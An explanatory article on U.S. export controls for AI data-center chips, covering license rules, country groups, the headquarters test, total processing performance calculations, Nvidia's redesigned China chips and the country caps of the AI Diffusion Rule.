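# Country and company caps on U.S. exports of AI data-center chips

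## How the United States controls AI chip exports and measures computing power

The United States restricts exports of the chips that run artificial intelligence in data centers. Most of its rules depend on how powerful a chip is and where it is going. Since 2024 officials have also proposed, written and partly abandoned limits on the total computing power that one country or one company may receive. The broadest of these, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, set caps for both countries and companies. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Two narrower limits on quantity are in force. One ties sales of certain chips to China to sales of the same chips in the United States. The other applies to data centers outside the United States that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

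### The chips and why buyers want thousands of them

An AI accelerator is a processor that very quickly multiplies large grids of numbers and adds up the products, which is mostly what training or running a neural network consists of. An ordinary computer processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an accelerator does many thousands. The usual reference point is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw video games. Google's tensor processing units and custom chips from several other firms do the same job as the H100.

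Training a large AI model takes many chips. An H100 can perform just under 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations, a size that large models passed some years ago, would take one H100 about 320 years and 10,000 of them about twelve days. Actual runs would take longer because real systems never hold their peak speed. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

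Buyers assemble AI chips into clusters, in which fast links let the chips exchange results as they work. The basic unit of a cluster is a server with several chips. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) describes a server with eight Blackwell chips, 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory in total and a power draw of up to about 14.3 kilowatts. Ten thousand such chips would fill 1,250 servers and could draw about 18 megawatts, not counting cooling.

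The number of chips a country receives matters to export policy. A country with a few hundred accelerators can do useful research, but training the most advanced models takes large clusters, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the government said the Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned about the worldwide spread of "large clusters of advanced computing integrated circuits".

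### License requirements, exceptions and review policies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and most of its power to write them comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

The EAR cover exports, reexports (when an item moves from one foreign country to another), and in-country transfers (when an item changes hands or use inside a foreign country). Factories in Taiwan produce most advanced accelerators, but the EAR still cover many of them because their design or manufacture depends on U.S. technology. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that such a chip stays under the EAR after a foreign company builds it into a board or server.

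Most goods leave the United States without a license. The exporter's first job is to check whether the item appears on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. Two entries matter most for AI:

- 3A090 covers the chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the entry in full. It names graphics, tensor and neural processors and custom-designed chips, and catches those above certain performance levels.
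- 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips, as the law firm Arent Fox set out in *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A seller therefore cannot escape the control by shipping a server in place of loose chips.

Some products have entries elsewhere on the list, for instance because of their encryption. If they contain a 3A090 chip, they go into special ".z" paragraphs of those entries.

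Whether the sale of a listed item needs a license from BIS depends on the combination of item, destination, recipient and use. An H100 bound for China needs a license, but one bound for Germany generally does not, unless another rule applies because of the buyer or the planned use.

A license exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions make sales without applying for the license they would otherwise need. Two exceptions in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) are Notified Advanced Computing, which requires the exporter to notify BIS, and Advanced Computing Authorized, which does not. Both can cover a powerful chip not designed or marketed for data centers, such as a top gaming card. Neither covers the H100 because it is a data-center chip in the highest-performance paragraph of 3A090.

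If a sale needs a license and no exception covers it, the exporter applies for one, and BIS and other agencies decide. The license review policy is their announced starting point. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless something is wrong. Case-by-case review has no stated preference for approval or denial. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal but may try to persuade the agencies otherwise, and under a policy of denial the chance of approval is even smaller. The review policy can change from a presumption of approval to a policy of denial, or the reverse, without any change to the license requirement.

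In January 2026, BIS shifted some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) predicted that the change would add about 100 license applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when refusal is not the default. The number of refusals understates how many sales a presumption of denial prevents, since many companies never apply.

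### Country groups and the headquarters test

The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered groups, and a country can belong to several at once. Group A consists mostly of members of international export-control arrangements and close partners. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for U.S. arms embargoes. D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch count repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

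BIS can move a country between groups and can also apply rules to it by name. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group with access to more license exceptions. That move alone would have ended the license requirement for some AI chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* shows that BIS kept the requirement by naming the country separately, then exempted a list of approved recipients.

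The November 2026 rule changed how export requirements apply to different countries. The table combines the accounts of A&O Shearman and the National Law Review. It covers only requirements based on where the chips are going or where the buyer has its headquarters. Rules based on use can also apply.

| Destination or buyer | License needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| China or Macau, certain lower-performance chips | Yes | Case by case, if the applicant meets set conditions |
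| Other sales involving arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, unless also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for approved recipients | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for U.S.-headquartered recipients if the supplier files monthly reports | Case by case |
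| Most other countries | No | None |

If licensing depended only on location, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a country that faces fewer restrictions and buy chips there. To prevent this, BIS has since November 2023 also required a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer is located. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this headquarters test to another section of the EAR, and after the government decided not to enforce that rule, some exporters wondered whether the test still applied. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

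The test would treat three companies in Singapore differently if each ordered Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The first is a subsidiary of a firm in Shenzhen, the second belongs to Singaporean investors, and the third is the local arm of an American cloud provider. Before November 2026, only the Chinese subsidiary needed a license. The law firm Greenberg Traurig used Singapore to illustrate this in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026). Now the Singaporean-owned company needs one too, and BIS will review its application case by case. The Chinese subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial. The American company needs no license if its supplier reports the sale.

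An exporter therefore has to find out who ultimately owns its customer, as well as where the chips will be delivered. The ownership test does not exempt buyers located in China, so chips for an American company's data center in Shanghai still need a license.

### Total processing performance

To write rules about powerful chips, BIS needs a number for power. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which the text of 3A090 defines like this:

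TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The trillions of operations per second advertised on a datasheet usually include that doubling, so one only has to multiply the advertised figure by the bit length.

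Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and chips commonly double their speed when the length halves. Multiplying speed by bit length roughly cancels out this speed difference. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 TPP, one of the thresholds in 3A090, with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

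If a chip handles several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. The speed used is the theoretical peak, taken from the highest figure the manufacturer publishes for "dense" grids of numbers. Manufacturers often advertise a faster speed for "sparse" grids, where many chips can skip some of the zeros, but the rules don't use that figure.

For example, Nvidia's datasheet for the standard data-center version of the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. An asterisk marks this as a sparse figure, and Nvidia (2024) explains in a footnote to an earlier datasheet that dense figures are half as high. Half of 1,979 is about 989, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800 TPP. The 8-bit figure gives the same result, since 3,958 halves to 1,979 and 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. At 64 bits the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, or about 4,300 TPP, but this result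 isn't used because the rule takes the highest value.

Nvidia rates its eight-chip Blackwell B200 server at 72 dense petaflops (144 sparse) at 4 bits. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second, so each chip performs 9,000 trillion dense operations per second. Multiplying 9,000 by 4 bits gives 36,000 TPP. Nvidia rates eight of the newer B300 chips at 108 dense petaflops, or 54,000 TPP per chip.

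Because TPP figures quickly reach the millions, people often divide them by 15,800 to get H100-equivalents. The last column below does the reverse for 12 million TPP, the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

| Chip | Dense speed (trillions per second) | Bits | TPP | H100-equivalents | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 1 | about 758 |
| B200 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 333 |
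| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 222 |

The rules call the combined TPP of all the chips in a shipment or data center "aggregate TPP." The version of BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* in force in August 2026 required applicants for AI chip licenses to calculate it and attach a purchase order.

TPP is easy to calculate from a datasheet, but it is a rough guide to what a cluster can do, partly because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, which helps considerably when running large models, yet 12 million TPP covers about the same number of either chip. BIS seems to recognize this problem, since it limited memory speed as well as TPP when it relaxed its policy on China in January 2026. The highest-value rule also distorts comparisons between chips. The B300's lead over the B200 in the table comes from its 4-bit speed, and a developer who trains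 models at 8 or 16 bits may see much less of that lead.

A limit written in TPP allows fewer chips as chips improve. A limit of 12 million TPP covers 758 H100s but only 222 B300s. This would suit a government worried about total computing power, but the computing power needed to stay near the frontier also grows, so a fixed limit becomes stricter over time unless someone revises it.

### Product, destination, recipient and quantity

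An export control can limit exports by product, destination, recipient or quantity. Entry 3A090 limits them by product, and the country groups limit them by destination. The headquarters test and the list of approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates limit them by recipient. For most of the history of chip controls, the United States relied almost entirely on these three kinds of limits. A buyer who met them could order as many chips as Nvidia would sell.

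Actual rules combine these four kinds of limits. The policy BIS adopted for China in January 2026 has a product limit (below 21,000 TPP, with the ceiling on memory speed), a destination (China or Macau) and a condition on recipients, who must screen their own customers. It also limits quantity. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller's American customers have received for use in the United States. This quantity limit is measured in units of the product, not in TPP.

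A "cap" here means a limit on the total quantity exported under all orders counted toward a country or a company. The quantity on an ordinary license is not a cap in this sense, because BIS generally approves only as many chips as the purchase order lists, and the same buyer can return with another order the next month.

Going over a cap usually changes how BIS reviews the next application. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have applied a policy of denial to further applications once licensed sales had used up a country's allocation. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter who cannot certify that shipments stay within the half-of-U.S.-sales limit returns to a presumption of denial. Crossing the November 2026 threshold instead creates the need for a license. In all three cases, an exporter breaks the law by shipping without a required license or by breaching the terms of one it holds,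 and exceeding the cap does not by itself make a sale a crime.

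## Controls by product: the chip rules of 2022 and 2023

### The supercomputer rules of the 1990s

A control by product restricts products that perform above a set threshold. The United States controlled supercomputers this way long before it controlled AI chips. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002), rewrote the rules for computers. The new policy measured computer performance in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and sorted countries into four tiers of rising concern. According to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, the policy ended license requirements for most computers up to 2,000 MTOPS. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe, needed no license at any level.

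The government raised the limits as ordinary computers improved. In October 2000, the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised the ceiling for license-free sales from 33,000 to 45,000 MTOPS in tier 2 and from 20,000 to 28,000 in tier 3. These ceilings applied to each machine, so a buyer in a tier 3 country could order one computer rated at 27,000 MTOPS or a hundred of them.

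Two months later, Congress's auditors at the GAO called the system ineffective in a second report, also titled *Export Controls*, because countries of concern could link many uncontrolled computers to exceed the performance limit. In January 2001 the government raised the tier 3 ceiling again, to 85,000 MTOPS, citing the clustering of ordinary personal computers as one reason.

In an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, the law firm Akin Gump linked the chip rules of 2022 to a change in policy described in a speech by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan. Sullivan rejected the old practice of staying only a couple of generations ahead and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Akin Gump also considered the controls unusual because the United States imposed them alone, aimed them at one country and applied them to commercial goods.

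### The October 2022 test

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 3A090 and required a license to send the chips in it to China, with a presumption of denial. A chip belonged in the entry only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length, was 4,800 or more. This is the scale that BIS renamed TPP a year later.
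- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all its connections in both directions but leaving out links to memory.

BIS included bandwidth because slow links leave the chips in a cluster waiting for each other's results. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* explained that slower transfer makes training take longer.

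Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, performs 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992 on the BIS scale, 4 percent above the performance threshold. Its links run at 600 GB/s, exactly the bandwidth threshold, so BIS probably designed the test with this chip in mind. The H100 far exceeded both thresholds.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by changing a chip to fail one of them. Its A800 was an A100 with the links slowed to 400 GB/s. Lee (2022) found in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese server makers were advertising the A800 about a month after BIS issued the rule. Nvidia told Lee that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, which mattered because 3A090 also covered chips that a user could reprogram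 to reach 600 GB/s. The H800 followed in March 2023 with links about half as fast as the H100's, and Reuters reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it.

The effect of the slower links on Chinese buyers is unclear. Lee quoted an analyst who called them a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. They should have made little difference for jobs that fit on one chip. A year after setting the 2022 test, BIS itself considered it too narrow and wrote that some chips outside the test offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

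The October 2022 rule also required a license for certain items if exporters knew the items would go into a "supercomputer" in China. BIS defined this as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. The provision applied to each installation separately, regardless of how much computing power a company or country had in total. Even a single installation was hard to track. One commenter warned BIS that a Chinese operator could start below the threshold and quietly upgrade later with parts from other suppliers.

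### The October 2023 revision

In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth condition. Nvidia had designed its China chips to avoid meeting that condition, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800, now fell under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, regardless of its bandwidth.

BIS also added a second way for a chip to qualify, based on performance density:

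performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with the newer, non-planar transistors. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 also fell under 3A090.a.

BIS added the density test because buyers might purchase "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combine them. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. A quarter-size H100 would have had a TPP of about 3,950, well under 4,800, but the same density, so the density test would have covered it. One-tenth of an H100, at about 1,580 TPP, would have escaped both tests, but a buyer would have needed to link ten of them to match one H100.

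BIS feared that customers would buy many weaker chips. It still regulated by product, controlling more kinds of chips without limiting how many uncontrolled chips customers could buy.

BIS created a second category, 3A090.b, for data-center chips less powerful than those in 3A090.a. An exporter could send these to China under the Notified Advanced Computing exception but had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. One notice before the first shipment covered several shipments under the same purchase order.

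The revision also covered many more countries. The 2022 rule had applied to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) added Macau the following January. The revision required a license for exports to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. This added 43 countries, according to one law firm's summary on Mondaq. The full list in another Mondaq summary includes Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Egypt and six Gulf states: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS feared that chips sold in the newly covered countries would end up in China. It set a presumption of approval for countries not under a U.S. arms embargo, so officials could monitor the trade without stopping most of it.

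BIS added the headquarters test in the same revision, citing public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China.

### How the H20 fit under the 2023 thresholds

Nvidia's next data-center chip for China was the H20. It performs 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368. It uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100 with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled, so its density is about 2.9. The table compares these figures with each threshold for data-center chips.

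| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Does the H20 (2,368 TPP, density 2.9) qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any | No, TPP too low |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | No, density too low |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | No, TPP too low by 32 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | No, density too low |

The H20 came closest to the 2,400 TPP threshold. At 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148, it would have reached that threshold and fallen into 3A090.b. Its large die also kept it out of that band, so the 2023 rule made inefficient use of silicon an advantage. If Nvidia had delivered the same speed from a die of 740 square millimeters or less, the density would have reached 3.2 and 3A090.b would have covered the chip.

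The rule also did not limit some features that make the H20 useful. Since the bandwidth between chips no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s links. The H20's memory, at 96 gigabytes and about 4 terabytes per second, is also larger and faster than the standard H100's, so the H20 is better at running trained models than one would expect from its TPP.

The next table compares the chips under both rules.

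| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

### What the rules left unlimited

After October 2023, a seller could ship any number of data-center chips if they were below the thresholds or went to a country not on the list, as long as no separate restriction applied to the buyer or the use. Nvidia could sell a Chinese company any number of H20s until April 2025, when the government told it that the chip needed a license. A Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia could buy any number of H100s without an application or notice to BIS.

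Sales of chips above the thresholds to listed countries needed a license, and BIS could refuse one because an order was too large. But it considered each application separately. Officials could take earlier shipments into account, but no rule set the total computing power that Saudi Arabia, for example, could receive, or the point at which approval would become less likely.

Outsiders could not work out a running total either. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to make any licensing data it released as complete as possible, including pending applications and licenses issued with restrictive conditions. BIS answered that the law generally requires it to keep certain licensing information confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest.

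### Arguments for and against product thresholds

Thresholds are fairly easy to administer. An exporter has to know the chip's specifications, where it is going and who owns the buyer. A quota would also require someone to add up shipments from competing sellers and choose between orders when the quota was nearly used up. Officials might have to check whether chips delivered two years earlier were still in the country.

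One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rules, and others found several ways to calculate the same chip's performance. BIS denied that the rules were so obscure but rewrote the calculation. Exporters then had to find out a chip's die area for the density test, and product datasheets often leave it out.

A threshold can also slow a buyer down by raising the cost of computing power. Replacing one H100 takes about 6.7 H20s, measured by TPP, and each H20 needs server space, network connections and electricity. This hurts a university more than a large internet company. BIS acknowledged that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could train large AI systems on the chips in 3A090.b, and the H20 sits just below that band. Replacing 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s, an expensive order but one that the 2023 rule allowed. Congress's auditors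 had found much the same problem with supercomputers in 2000.

Opponents of relying on thresholds can also point to Nvidia's redesigns. Manufacturers can see from a published threshold exactly how capable a legal chip can be. Fortune (2023) reported that the controls threatened to cost Nvidia hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which gave the company a strong incentive to design chips just within the limits. BIS took a year to close the gap that had let Nvidia export the A800, and Nvidia then built the H20 to fit the new limits.

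BIS could lower the thresholds each time chips were redesigned, but that would cover more ordinary products. It had already exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that were not designed or marketed for data centers, so that the new limits would not gradually spread to consumer hardware. Lower thresholds would also have cost American companies sales of less risky chips. The redesigns are therefore a serious problem for thresholds if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, but weaker evidence against them if the aim is only to keep the best chips out of China.

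The objection most relevant to country caps concerns large clusters outside China. A data center in the Gulf could grow through a series of licenses, each with a presumption of approval, and one in an unlisted country could grow with no licenses at all. The headquarters test kept Chinese companies from buying the chips for such a site, but they could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. A commenter raised this possibility after the 2022 rule. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, and it asked cloud providers and others for comments on how to regulate such rentals.

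## A cap for each country: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The first public sign of country caps came on October 15, 2024, in Bloomberg Law's *US Discusses Capping Nvidia AI Chip Sales to Some Countries* (2024). Unnamed sources said Biden administration officials had discussed capping export licenses for certain countries, mainly in the Persian Gulf, where buyers wanted large AI data centers and could afford them. Friedland (2024), in *Commerce Considering Country-Specific Chip Export Caps*, linked the idea to a new BIS process for approving trusted foreign data centers in advance. Friedland thought the two measures together could preserve a lucrative trade while keeping chips sold to the Middle East out of China.

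Three months later, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which set a cap for each of about 150 countries. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. By then the new administration had decided to withdraw the rule, and BIS had told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No country reached its cap, so any judgment of the design has to rely on the rule's text and forecasts of demand.

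### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

The Gulf states had needed licenses for advanced AI chips since October 2023. The best-known case concerned G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), approval took months of talks, during which G42 divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei technology and partnered with Microsoft. Officials liked the result but doubted that they could repeat the process for every country and deal.

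In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, RAND researcher Heim called the same case a triggering moment because it made officials ask whether they would have to decide afresh each time. He also pointed out that the government could attach any conditions it liked to such a license without the public knowing. A published rule would at least tell buyers what they had to do.

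In the rule's preamble, BIS cited U.S. intelligence assessments that advanced AI models could support military applications, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS also expected large benefits from the same models if trustworthy organizations ran them securely. It therefore wanted to control where the largest clusters went without ending the trade in chips.

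One purpose of the cap was to make smuggling harder. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) observed that after the United States put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and predicted that it would move again if BIS controlled only the new hotspots. A worldwide license requirement would leave smugglers fewer uncontrolled countries to use. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), added that a cap would leave fewer surplus chips that could eventually reach China.

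The rule also aimed to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, as National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Other countries would still get enough chips to develop models "short of the frontier", a phrase from the rule quoted in The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Washington could also use the cap to bargain, by offering a higher one to governments that cooperated.

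### The three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which many writers call tiers 1, 2 and 3. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) lists the members of each.

The favored group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A license exception covered buyers located in these countries if their ultimate parent was also headquartered in one of them, and there was no cap on what they could receive.

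The rule was strictest for Macau and the 23 countries then under arms embargo, keeping the existing presumption of denial for exports of any quantity. The headquarters test extended this presumption to their companies abroad.

Every other country was in the middle group, the only one with country caps. The group included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, most of Africa and 19 of NATO's 32 members.

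The rule affected countries in the middle group differently. Saudi Arabia already needed licenses, but could now expect approval up to a published quantity. A Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia had been able to buy as many H100s as it wanted, but would now need a license and face a limit. CSIS noted that chips might even become easier to get for some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia.

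### How the allocation would have worked

The regulation called each country's cap its "country allocation". It set the same allocation for every country in the middle group, 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The full text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies.

Suppose a Malaysian company without any special status had ordered 10,000 H100s in June 2025. The sale would have gone through these steps:

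1. The exporter needs a license, because the rule requires one for any destination worldwide and no exception covers an order of this size from a middle-group buyer.
2. The exporter applies, attaches the purchase order and states the total computing power, which is 10,000 × 15,800, or 158 million TPP.
3. BIS compares this with what it has already licensed for Malaysia. If the total is still within 790 million, it reviews the application under a presumption of approval.
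4. If BIS grants the license, the 158 million TPP counts against Malaysia's allocation and four-fifths of it remains for other buyers.

Five such orders would have used up the amount. BIS would then have reviewed applications under a policy of denial. The regulation and BIS's press release both use that term, which is stricter than a presumption of denial.

The allocation was a single total for three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more unless BIS raised the figure. BIS and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy planned to review the allocations for later years annually. BIS said in the questions and answers in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that a three-year figure would give industry some predictability. It declined to set figures for later years because security needs and the AI industry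 were changing too fast.

A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100 percent, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these arrangements as aligning a country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The regulation included a list of qualifying countries, but the list was empty when BIS published it.

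BIS also set up a public dashboard to show each country's allocation and how much of it BIS had licensed. Previously, outsiders had no way to add up what a country had received. A national total would have let buyers and foreign governments see how much was left without revealing who had bought the chips.

### What counted toward the total

BIS intended to add up the TPP of the chips and computers it licensed for each country from the start of 2025. The total excluded several large categories.

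| Chips going to a middle-group country | Counted toward its allocation? |
|---|---|
| H100s, B200s and other chips in 3A090.a, exported under an ordinary license | Yes |
| The same chips, sent to a validated end user | No, separate limits per company |
| The same chips, in orders small enough for a new license exception | No, separate annual limit per buyer |
| Any chips exported before 2025 | No |
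| Data-center chips below the 3A090.a thresholds, such as the H20 | No |

*Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that the H20 was exempt from the cap. A country that had used up its allocation could therefore go on buying H20s, so the cap had the same weakness as the 2023 thresholds.

A chip counted against the allocation of the country where it would operate, even if a foreign company owned it. In BIS's example, everything licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's allocation. The regulation was unclear about how BIS would treat applications from an American company without that status once the allocation was used up. One paragraph set a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in favored countries, including American ones, but another set a policy of denial once the host country had no allocation left.

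The text also left some doubt about what the total measured. It described the allocation as a "permitted cumulative installed base", which suggests chips in place, but the calculation added up licenses, so a chip that had broken down or moved abroad would still count. The separate limits for validated end users excluded chips lost to failure, relocation or resale. The rule also had no provision for returning TPP to the allocation if a license expired before the exporter shipped anything.

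The start date also affected countries unevenly. Licenses for Saudi Arabia would have counted from January 2025. Exports to Malaysia needed no license until May 15, so buyers there apparently had four months to stock up on chips that would not have counted toward the country's cap, although BIS said on its website that exports would count from January 1.

### How many chips 790 million TPP buys

BIS almost certainly derived the cap of 790 million TPP from a number of chips, since 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each come to exactly that total. The White House described the cap as 50,000 advanced GPUs. But by the time the rule appeared, Nvidia was replacing the H100 with its Blackwell chips, and the cap allowed far fewer of those.

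| Chip | TPP | Chips in one allocation | Chips in a doubled allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 158,000 | about 316,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 50,000 | about 100,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 21,900 | about 43,900 |
| B300 | 54,000 | about 14,600 | about 29,300 |

CSIS did a similar calculation and extended it to 2027. Assuming that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, it estimated that an allocation would cover only about 6,400 chips of the kind sold that year, and concluded that the caps were less generous than they looked.

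That conclusion needs some care, because 21,900 B200s can do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s. A buyer who gets fewer but faster chips can have the same computing power and need fewer servers. The buyer does lose computing power when a chip's TPP overstates its usefulness. For example, if a developer trains at 16 bits and the B300 is no faster than the B200 at that precision, an allocation used for B300s provides about a third less useful computing power than one used for B200s. The cap also shrinks relative to the clusters that companies in the favored countries are building.

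The three-year allocation for a country in the middle group, if used entirely for B200s, would fill about 2,740 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which can draw about 39 megawatts before cooling. CSIS cited a planned 100-megawatt G42 campus in Ajman, which could power roughly two such allocations if cooling adds a quarter to the power. It also cited a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that gigawatt-scale campuses would open in the United States within two years. With the same allowance for cooling, a one-gigawatt campus full of B200 servers would hold about 450,000 chips, or some 20 times the allocation.

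An allocation was still large compared with the clusters used to train earlier models. CSIS estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s, or 125 million TPP, which is less than a sixth of one allocation.

The cap probably would not have kept a determined country from training a frontier model. The rule's controls on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) began at 10^26 training operations, a level that no existing model had reached, according to Carnegie Endowment's January article. A cluster of 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days at peak speed, or about two months at 40 percent of peak. A country that put its whole allocation of 790 million TPP into one cluster could therefore have trained a model at that level. BIS could still have refused to license such a cluster or attached conditions to the license, and few countries would have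 wanted to use three years' supply on a single project.

In a related objection, an article in The Diplomat argued that a limit of 50,000 GPUs was no obstacle to building a top model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a strong model on Nvidia chips with reduced link speeds and published its methods. DeepSeek's result shows that a cap on chips can't determine how good a country's models are. The cap could still matter, since a developer with ten times the chips can use the same methods, and serving a popular model also takes many chips.

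### One figure for India and for Tuvalu

Every country in the middle group had the same cap of 790 million TPP. This allowed India, with over 1.4 billion people, about one H100 for every 29,000 inhabitants, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, five H100s per inhabitant.

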